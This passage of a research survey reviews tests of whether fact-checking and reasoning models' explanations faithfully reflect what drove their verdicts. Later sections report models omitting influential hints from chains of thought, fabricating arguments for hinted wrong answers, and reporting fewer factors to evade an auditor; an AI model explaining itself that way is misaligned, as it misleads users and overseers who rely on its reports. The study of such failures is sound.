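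Deng and colleagues also train models to pass the test. Their method, REAL, shows the model each claim twice. The model should give the correct verdict and cite the right sentences when it sees the full text, and answer "not enough information" and cite nothing when those sentences are deleted. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to justify each label, but not all the evidence that could justify it. Deleting the marked sentences can therefore leave valid evidence behind, and training would then penalize a correct answer. To reduce this problem, the researchers had three other language models look for more evidence and added the sentences that most of them chose. On all four datasets in the study, models trained this way depended more on the presence of evidence than models with standard fine-tuning.

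Deleting evidence can test only whether the verdict depends on that evidence being present. Suppose a model checks a claim about a city's unemployment against a sentence that gives rates of 4.1% and 6.0% for two different years. If the model has memorized the city's figures, it could learn to answer "refuted" whenever some sentence gives rates for both years, and "not enough information" otherwise. It would pass every deletion test without comparing the two rates. Detecting this would require leaving the sentence in place and changing one of the numbers.

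## Does a written explanation mention what changed the verdict?

Changing 6.0% to 8.2% in the unemployment table tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. If it does, the verdict should switch from "refuted" to "supported", and the new justification should cite 8.2%.

Suppose the table keeps its original figures and someone adds a speaker's name to the claim. The name goes in a separate field, because a claim reworded as "the mayor said that unemployment doubled" could be true regardless of the table. The name has no bearing on whether 6.0 is twice 4.1, so the verdict should not change. If it changes to "supported" anyway, and the explanation is that unemployment rose steeply from 4.1% to 6.0%, the explanation is unfaithful. Only the name was different, so it caused the change, and the explanation doesn't mention it. "Supported, because this speaker is usually right" would be a poor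 argument, but it would show the reader what changed the verdict.

### Inserting words until the label changes

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, built an automatic test from insertions like this:

1. A model labels an input and explains the label.
2. A program inserts a word or short phrase, and the model labels and explains the new input.
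3. If the label stays the same, the program tries another insertion.
4. If the label changes, the program looks for the inserted words in the new explanation. If none of them appear, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the model classifies whether "a tall person in a suit" follows from a text about a man in a black suit playing with his symphony. It outputs "neutral", because the text doesn't give his height. After the program changes "suit" to "blue suit", the model outputs "contradiction". That is reasonable, since the suit is black, but the explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

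Some of the insertions were random adjectives and adverbs. Others came from a copy of T5 that the researchers trained to fill gaps with words that suit a chosen label. They tried each method up to 16 times per input.

The tasks tested inference and commonsense reasoning, not fact-checking. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoS-E, it answers multiple-choice commonsense questions, and in ComVE, it decides which of two sentences violates common sense. For each dataset, the table gives the results for the set-up with the highest overall failure rate.

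| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Share of those with an unmentioned insertion | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| CoS-E | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| ComVE | 62% | 84% | 52% |

The last column gives the share of inputs with at least one failure in up to 32 attempts, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. More attempts could only raise the rate. The explanations also came from T5-base, a small model by current standards.

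The e-SNLI results are the most relevant to verifiers, because the first sentence in each pair serves as the evidence and the second as the claim. But the sentences describe anonymous people in everyday scenes, so a model has no stored facts about them that it could rely on instead of the text, as it would when checking claims about politicians.

Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word might change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. They still expect the explanation to mention the word, since the label changed when it was added. That seems fair for the speaker's name, which a reader would want to know about even if it affected the label only indirectly.

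### Turning the explanation back into an input

Another test in the same paper checks whether the stated reasons are enough for the label by building a new input from the explanation and running the model on it. In one example, a model did not infer from a description of people talking outside a building that they were having a chat before work. Its explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when the input was only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model labelled the second sentence as following from the first.

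The researchers could rebuild inputs only where explanations had a regular form. Many e-SNLI explanations fit templates such as "X is the same as Y", so they could rebuild inputs for 39% to 45% of the test set. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence in each pair with the explanation. The label changed for 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI inputs, or about a fifth of the rebuilt ones. For ComVE, it changed for 23% to 40% of inputs.

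The natural equivalent for a verifier would be to replace the evidence with the justification and ask for the verdict again. The unemployment justification would pass easily because it gives both figures and the percentage increase. A verifier that compares figures should still answer "refuted", and so should one that reacts only to the word "doubled". The test can therefore detect a justification that is too weak to support the verdict, but not whether a good justification had any part in producing it.

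### Explanations that mention everything

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. They also criticize the test for measuring a word's influence by whether it changes the top label. The test counts a word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51%, if that makes it the top label, but may ignore one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

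Their version measures the whole shift in the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × the sum over all labels of |probability after − probability before|

Suppose adding the speaker's name changes the probabilities for the unemployment claim as follows:

| Verdict | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Supported | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
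| Not enough information | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The TVD is ½ × 0.76 = 0.38. The verdict is still "refuted", so the original test would try another insertion, but the name clearly had a large effect.

The researchers repeat this for many insertions and calculate the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A positive correlation means that explanations are more likely to mention the inserted words that mattered than those that didn't. Copying the whole input into the explanation no longer improves the score, because the copy includes every inserted word, whether or not it mattered.

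They tested Llama 2 models on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, another set of commonsense questions. These are the results for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Unmentioned when the label changed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the original test and worst on the new one. Its explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. Long fact-checking justifications that restate the claim and most of the evidence could score misleadingly well for the same reason.

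*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 75 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations on every measure, but one of the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, still failed to mention a word that changed its answer. Given a text about an older man sweeping the ground near a building, it was 99.8% confident that the text left open whether he was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it was 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, and it explained only that sweeping the ground implies being outside.

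The 2025 paper also reports a simpler correlation that uses only whether the label changed. Across all the settings, it accounted for 92% of the variation in the full version. The simpler version is useful for testing commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

Both correlations depend on how often the insertions affect the verdict. Suppose a verifier's explanations mention 70% of the insertions that change its verdict and 30% of those that don't. The simpler correlation is 0.40 if half of all insertions change the verdict, but only 0.25 if one in ten does. A good verifier should ignore most irrelevant insertions, so it could score lower than an erratic one whose explanations are equally informative. To avoid this, the researchers propose asking for both concise and comprehensive explanations, and scoring how well the mentions distinguish influential insertions from the others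 at each level of detail.

### Do these tests measure only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other and don't examine the internal process that produced them. An answer and an explanation could agree even if unrelated parts of the model produced them. On this view, an explanation must be consistent with the model's answers to be faithful, but consistency isn't enough. Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely, which would be surprising if the tests all measured one property.

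The objection is much stronger against passes than against failures. When an insertion flips a verdict, it has caused the change, so an explanation that omits it has left out a cause. A failure is therefore more than a mismatch between two outputs. A pass shows much less, because the test only checks whether a word appears. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would pass if it contained the right words.

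An explanation may not be unfaithful just because separate internal processes produced it and the verdict. If faithfulness means accurately describing what produced the verdict, a description could be accurate even if a different part of the model wrote it. But readers would have little reason to expect it to stay accurate on new claims.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no insertions. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. If a verifier refuted the unemployment claim because of the word "doubled", that word should contribute most to the verdict, while 4.1% and 6.0% should contribute most to the justification. CC-SHAP could detect this mismatch even though the justification is true and well argued. Parcalabescu and Frank still describe it as a measure of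 self-consistency rather than faithfulness, though one that comes closer to the model's workings.

### Swapping the evidence under a fixed claim

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They then kept each claim fixed and swapped its evidence for evidence with a different label. A classifier that used only the model's internal activations for the evidence gave the new evidence's label about 46% of the time and the original label about 23%.

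In a version of the experiment with a model trained from scratch, the classifier followed the new evidence in 39% of cases when it read the activations for the evidence and in 96% when it read those for the claim. The 96% doesn't fit the authors' explanation that accuracy is high with the claim visible because of cues in the claim's wording. The claim was the same before and after the swap, so a classifier that relied on its wording would have kept the original label.

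The order of the text is a more likely explanation for the low figures. These models process text from left to right, and the evidence apparently came before the claim. Of the two, only the activations for the claim can therefore reflect both texts. If so, the low figures don't show that the model ignored the evidence.

These results concern a verifier's labels and activations, not its written explanations. The paper does examine written explanations in an experiment on computer code, where a model correctly labelled the properties of a sorting program but its explanation described a program that adds up a list. The model was trained on programs deliberately paired with the wrong explanations, so the experiment's design partly caused the mismatch. The experiment still shows that a model's activations can contain the right information while its explanation is about something else.

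### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A faithful explanation should also help people predict the model's verdict when the evidence changes. Someone who reads that the unemployment claim is false because a 46% rise is not a doubling should expect the verdict to become "supported" if the figure in the table is changed to 8.2%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another language model, the predictor, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the tested model's answer to the new question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

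gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%.

The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs described real records that differed in at most two features, so the changes were more natural than random insertions. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. Perfect scores weren't possible, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. This limited Qwen3-32B's gain to about 78%, and its actual gain was 36%.

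Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, its answer was to swerve.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, so a model with no access to the original decision provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Different models may often decide for similar reasons, so the replacements could be accurate too. But much of the benefit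 may come from a sensible account of why any model would give that answer.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with open-ended prompts. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30. The researchers then asked predictors whether particular edits would change a behaviour. For all five predictors, explanations from two untrained Qwen models gave no improvement over reading the original conversation.

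They suggest that the result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the tasks. One study used classification with a few listed features, and the other used odd mistakes in long conversations. A verifier chooses from a few labels, as in the classification study, but it reads free text in which almost any word might matter, as in the conversation study. Neither study tested fact-checking, so both give only indirect evidence about how well a justification would predict a verifier's next verdict.

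Looking inside the model, as Parcalabescu and Frank recommend, didn't help with these predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictors three tools that interpret a model's activations, but the predictors did no better with any of them than by reading the conversation. The tools' outputs almost never contained a claim that one thing had caused another.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

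Human-written explanations describe how people reach an answer, so the data for this kind of training has to come from experiments on the model itself. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out each word of an input in turn to find the one that most affected the model's answer. They then trained the model to explain its answer by naming that word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer changes.

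An explanation counted as faithful if making the corresponding edit changed the answer. Scores improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style of explanation. For the larger model on sentiment analysis, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14% to 26% when the model named the word, and from 30% to 60% when it replaced the word. Training in one style also improved scores in the others. Results were weaker on SNLI, the inference dataset behind e-SNLI and the task closest to fact-checking. There, the larger model got slightly worse in two of the three styles.

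In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the insertion test. They rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that hadn't. Each kind made up half of the data, so a model that always or never mentioned insertions would earn the reward only half the time. On random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain may have come from changes in the models' answers, because the researchers labelled insertions as influential or not before training and didn't update the labels.

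The gains carried over to new datasets but much less to new kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama's correlation was 0.18 for phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no similar effect. Training on such phrases didn't help either model with random words. A verifier trained to disclose the influence of inserted adjectives might therefore still fail to disclose the influence of a speaker's name.

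The models also learned to recognize an influence more easily than to explain it. Cheah and colleagues trained other copies of the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies became fairly good at this, but still gave generic explanations that didn't mention the insertion.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Qwen3-8B on the results of their experiments. One test used moral questions to which a user had added an opinion. After training in yes-or-no prediction, the model predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it wasn't. A copy trained to write explanations attributed its answer to the opinion in 84% of the first group and 82% of the second, so its explanations gave almost no information about when the opinion mattered. On the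 open-ended prompts, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

The yes-or-no training did carry over to new kinds of prompt. On these, the trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. This suggests that a separate model could learn to warn a fact-checker's users when a verdict probably depends on something irrelevant, even if the verifier's own explanations never mention it.

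Rewarding disclosure can also backfire. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that when an auditor mainly checks the factors a model reports as important, the model can avoid penalties by reporting fewer of them. Their remedy is to reserve some checks for factors chosen independently of what the model reports. An auditor of the unemployment verifier would then sometimes add or remove the speaker's name even when the justification discusses only the figures.

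## Do a model's verdict and its explanation agree?

The simplest check, which requires no edits to the input, is whether the explanation supports the verdict beside it. Suppose the unemployment verifier returned "refuted" but explained that the rate had doubled from 4.1% to 8.2%. A reader couldn't tell whether to believe the verdict or the explanation.

How easily this happens depends partly on how the system produces its two outputs. (An encoder is the part of a network that turns text into numbers for the other parts to use.)

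| Design | What links the explanation to the verdict | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | At most the verdict, if the first model passes it to the second | The second model has no access to the first one's reasons |
| A shared encoder with two outputs | The encoded claim and evidence | Each output can use different parts of the encoding |
| One model that writes both | The same weights, plus whichever text comes first | The model can learn both tasks without using the same information for each |

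The last design is now easy to build. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, simply prompts a language model for a verdict and an explanation. *Tell Me Why*, by Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, tested language models on public health claims with the two tasks separate and combined.

### The first joint model

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first fact-checker trained to give verdicts and explanations together. The model uses a small version of BERT to process a claim and PolitiFact's article about it (39 sentences on average). One output selects four sentences as the explanation, and the other chooses among PolitiFact's six verdicts. The layers between BERT and these outputs let the model use some of what it learns from each task in the other.

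Joint training raised the macro-F1 of the verdicts only from 0.313 to 0.323. The explanations became slightly less similar to PolitiFact's own short justifications, but annotators ranked them a little higher overall. For the claim that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, a model trained only to explain mostly picked sentences that repeat the claim. The joint model also picked one with the number of modifications cancelled, 699,924, slightly more than half.

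The researchers then had two annotators read each explanation and infer the verdict from it. The annotators chose between true, false and insufficient information.

| Source of the explanation | Both right | Both wrong | Both "insufficient" | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's justification | 40.3% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 46.8% |
| Model trained only to explain | 23.7% | 11.3% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
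| Joint model | 30.0% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 42.5% |

The joint model did slightly better, with percentages that correspond to 24 explanations out of 80, compared with 19. The annotators also disagreed about nearly half of PolitiFact's own justifications, so the test is noisy.

More importantly, annotators were counted as right when they matched PolitiFact's verdict, not the model's. The model's verdicts were often wrong, so an explanation that led readers to PolitiFact's verdict could easily contradict the model's. The test measures how informative an explanation is, not whether it agrees with the model's verdict.

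### Separate models that usually agree

In *E-BART*, Brand, Roitero and colleagues compared explanations with the system's own verdicts. They argue that when separate models produce the verdict and the explanation, the explanation doesn't describe the system's own decisions, and the verdict model stays as opaque as before. They describe one such system, Kotonya and Toni's 2020 fact-checker for public health claims, which predicts the verdict with one model and summarizes the evidence with another.

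Their alternative, E-BART, adds a verdict output to BART, a language model that can both classify and write. E-BART writes its explanation first and then computes the verdict from its internal state at the end of that text, so the explanation can influence the verdict. They trained it on FEVER claims with explanations written by GPT-3 and, for comparison, trained two separate BART models on the same data.

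To measure agreement, they trained another model, the judge, to predict the verdict from a claim and its explanation. These are the results without the "not enough info" claims:

| | E-BART | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Judge's verdict matches the system's | 91.8% | 90.4% |

Brand and colleagues call this some evidence for joint models, but not conclusive evidence. The difference is only 1.4 points, and the two systems were trained with different batch sizes, which could explain part of it.

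The 90.4% agreement is more interesting than the gap because the separate explanation model had no information about how the other model chose its verdict. Two systems that are usually right will usually agree. If the verdict and the explanation each pointed to the right answer 88% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of claims. Errors tend to fall on the same difficult claims, which raises the figure. The judge also reads the claim, and the wording of FEVER's claims gives away some of the answers.

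High agreement is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove it, since a text generator prompted to justify a given verdict will nearly always produce an explanation that matches it.

A faithful explanation can fail an agreement test. For example, a model might accurately explain a bad verdict by writing, "Refuted, because claims with 'doubled' tend to be false, although the table shows that the rate doubled." A judge who relied on the facts in that explanation would answer "supported". A newsroom that publishes the verdict and explanation together needs them to agree, but a developer looking for faults would rather see the mismatch.

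E-BART also produced some odd mismatches between verdict and explanation. For example, it correctly supported the claim that CBS is the network that aired *The Millers*. Its explanation was that the show aired on CBS, but that the evidence doesn't establish whether CBS was the network that aired it.

### Explanations that contradict themselves or each other

Kotonya and Toni proposed three coherence properties in their 2020 work on health claims. An explanation has strong global coherence if every sentence in it entails the claim, and weak global coherence if no sentence contradicts the claim. It has local coherence if no two of its sentences contradict each other. The first two must be reversed for refuted claims, because a good explanation should then contradict the claim. People judged whether the explanations had these properties, and the researchers also estimated them automatically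 with natural language inference models. The properties concern only the claim and the explanation's text, so an explanation could have all three regardless of what produced the verdict.

Explanations that are each coherent can also contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictory pairs among the explanations written by a model trained on e-SNLI. Their program reverses one of the model's explanations, for example by deleting "not". A second model then guesses an input that might lead the first model to write the reversed version.

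One text describes a man snowboarding in midair. The model answered that "A guy is outside in the snow" follows from the text, because "Snowboarding is done outside". It then answered that "The guy is outside" contradicts the same text, because "Snowboarding is not done outside". Each explanation fits its label, so a check for agreement between label and explanation would pass both.

The search found about 443 distinct pairs with realistic inputs from 9,824 test examples, a success rate of around 4.5%. Three manual searches for contradictions found none, so they may be rare in ordinary use.

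A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a system that answers two questions about the same photograph, explaining once that it contains a dog and once that it doesn't. The system may have detected the dog while processing only one of the questions. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in how the system decided. A faulty decision process also seems the likelier problem in the snowboarding example, because this model predicts its label from the explanation alone.

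### Mismatches in language models

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested four early language models by showing them a few worked examples with explanations. An explanation counted as consistent if it implied the model's answer, and as factual if it matched the supplied text. In one inconsistent case, InstructGPT correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

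With the right prompt format, over 80% of InstructGPT's explanations were consistent with its answers on all three datasets. Fewer were factual on the two datasets where the researchers measured this. But the results depended heavily on the format. On a set of artificial puzzles, putting the explanation before the answer instead of after it lowered the share of consistent explanations from 95.2% to 64.8% and raised the share of factual ones from 51.6% to 72.8%.

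Agreement was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. On the puzzles with the answer first, treating factual explanations as a sign of a correct answer would have worked in 89.6% of cases, compared with 57.2% for explanations consistent with the answer.

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones still produce mismatches. *CAAFC* (2026), a paper on detecting and correcting misinformation, includes an example in which a GPT model checked a claim about ultrasound estimates of a baby's weight and caesarean births. The model labelled the claim false, even though its justification, as quoted in the paper, was that a related finding "strengthened" the claim. One example doesn't show how often this happens. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, 44% of justifications contradicted their verdict, but the researchers had forced the model to keep a wrong verdict, so that figure doesn't show the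 ordinary rate either.

Studies that score only the verdict label can't show how often a model's verdict and explanation agree. Pavlíček and colleagues, for instance, state that their measures don't show whether the findings behind a verdict justify it.

### Do the verdict and the explanation depend on the same input?

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked for a deeper connection between a model's label and its explanation than whether they agree. They point out that a large model could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations equally well without using shared information for both. They tested whether the two tasks share information in T5 models that write a label and then an explanation, using commonsense questions and natural language inference.

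Their first test adds random noise to the numerical representations of the input words. If the labels become wrong while the explanations stay good, or the reverse, the two can't be strongly linked. On one set of commonsense questions, both stayed good until the variance of the noise reached 15, and both were poor at 20. One question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The model at first answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At a variance of 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

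The second test masks the words that most affect the label and checks whether this harms the explanations more than masking random words does. It then does the reverse, masking the words that most affect the explanation and checking the label. The researchers retrained the model on the masked text each time, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. T5 passed both tests on all three datasets.

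Wiegreffe and colleagues say these properties are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test looks particularly easy to pass, since enough noise would ruin the output of any two models that read the same input. The masking test is stricter, but a verifier that detects two unemployment rates without comparing them could still pass it, because masking the rates would damage both the verdict and the justification.

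### Explanations written for a known verdict

Part of the difficulty comes from the training data. The crowd workers who wrote e-SNLI's explanations explained a label they already had. PolitiFact's justifications likewise summarize a ruling its journalists have already made. A model that imitates such texts learns to argue for a given answer, which is a different skill from reporting how it reached one.

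Developers create similar data when they have questions and good answers but no reasoning to connect them. They show a language model both and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how much the visible answer shapes this reasoning, in three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, with rarer words counting more.
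- Trajectory anchoring is how much less uncertain the model is about each next word when it can see the answer, averaged over the reasoning.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer becomes to predict once one has the reasoning.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced lexical anchoring but increased trajectory anchoring, so the reasoning looked more independent while depending more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model must keep track of an answer to avoid it. All three measures fell when they instead asked the model first for an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the result, and then for reasoning that followed the outline.

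Their questions came from general chatbot use, but fact-checking data has a similar weakness. In the PolitiFact dataset that Atanasova and colleagues used, the justifications omit any sentence containing words that indicate the verdict, but journalists wrote the remaining sentences to support that verdict.

### How FaithLens filters and rewards explanations

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, train a model with 8 billion parameters to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain the decision. (The "faith" in the name refers to groundedness.) To create the training data, they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a document and a claim, and it wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. The prompt didn't include the correct verdict, which avoids the problem that Peng and colleagues describe. The correct verdict came in afterwards, through three filters:

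1. The first discards any example with a wrong verdict.
2. The second keeps an explanation only if adding it to the reasoning makes Llama 3.1 8B, the model they are about to train, more confident in the correct verdict.
3. The third keeps an example only if showing it to Llama as a demonstration raises its confidence in the correct verdict for at least half of a varied set of other claims.

The filters cut 52,000 examples to 28,000. After training on the remaining examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It earns one point for a correct verdict, one for the required format, and one if its explanation leads a "novice", an untrained copy of Llama, to the correct verdict.

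FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 over 12 datasets, close to GPT-5.2's 86.1. GPT-4.1 rated its explanations 90.4 on average for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, compared with 84.7 for a version trained without the explanation reward. But GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so the ratings don't cover what FaithLens writes when it is wrong, which is when readers most need a warning.

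The explanation reward depends on the correct verdict and ignores the one FaithLens gave. Leaving out the point for format, there are four possible outcomes:

| FaithLens's verdict | Novice's verdict after reading the explanation | Do they match? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | 0 |

The training rewards an explanation for agreeing with the verdict only when the verdict is right. When the verdict is wrong, an explanation that contradicts it gets a higher reward than one that agrees. The mismatch might help readers by alerting them to the error.

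The novice also sees the document and the claim, so an explanation earns its point whenever the novice would have been right without it. The second filter handles this better, because it compares Llama's confidence with and without the explanation. FaithLens writes its explanation before its verdict, so the explanation may well influence the verdict, but FaithLens would earn the same points if the verdict ignored the explanation.

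## Does step-by-step reasoning produce the verdict or justify it afterwards?

A language model that reasons before it answers writes its verdict last, but the verdict may be fixed much earlier. The model has already processed the claim and the evidence when it starts writing its reasoning. If asked at that point for an immediate verdict on the unemployment claim, it might give "refuted" a probability of 0.95. Readers would see the same text whether the reasoning that follows could still change this verdict or only justified it.

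*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a case in which researchers found an early answer of this kind inside a model. The model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. Two methods of interpreting its activations indicated that it was reusing that answer. A verifier could likewise ignore its search results and repeat an earlier verdict.

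### Hints that sway the answer

The oldest test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. It resembles the word-insertion tests, except that the planted material suggests an answer and the model writes its explanation before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 version in which Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position (B, for example). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and gave detailed arguments for wrong answers.

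*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, mention the hints that influence their answers. One hint was that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A. Another was hidden in false "metadata" attached to the question. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that chains of thought that omitted the hint were much longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions.

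The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer when a hint pointed there. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

The rates depend a lot on which hints are used and who judges whether they were mentioned. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which R1 acknowledged hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's training in reasoning.

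A fact-checker's users usually read a short final justification and may never see the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared chains of thought with visible answers in 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8%, neither mentioned it. Only about a third of the visible answers mentioned the hint, so a published justification could omit an influence that the developer can see in the chain of thought.

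*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A neural network does many things in parallel, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave most of them out. This is a good reason not to expect every influence to appear, but a weaker defence of leaving out the hint, because the tests select cases where the hint decided the answer.

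An omitted hint also doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the verdict. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the steps in such chains of thought often contribute to the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards, and the model may leave out the hint simply because mentioning it doesn't help with the task. For example, a verifier that has seen a user's opinion might look harder for figures that agree with it, and then base its verdict on those figures. The reasoning would have contributed to the verdict, but readers wouldn't learn that the user's opinion had influenced it.

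### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning instead of the question, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably didn't decide it.

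In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In this case, the answer clearly depended on the written calculation.

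For each task, a curve shows how often the model's answer matched its original answer as the model saw more of the reasoning. The score is the area above that curve. A score of 0 means the answer stayed the same no matter how early the reasoning was cut off or the mistake appeared.

| Task | Score, cutting | Score, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
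| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the science questions. Of the eight tasks, the most similar to fact-checking is TruthfulQA, which asks factual questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its rate was much closer to that of the science questions than to that of the algebra problems.

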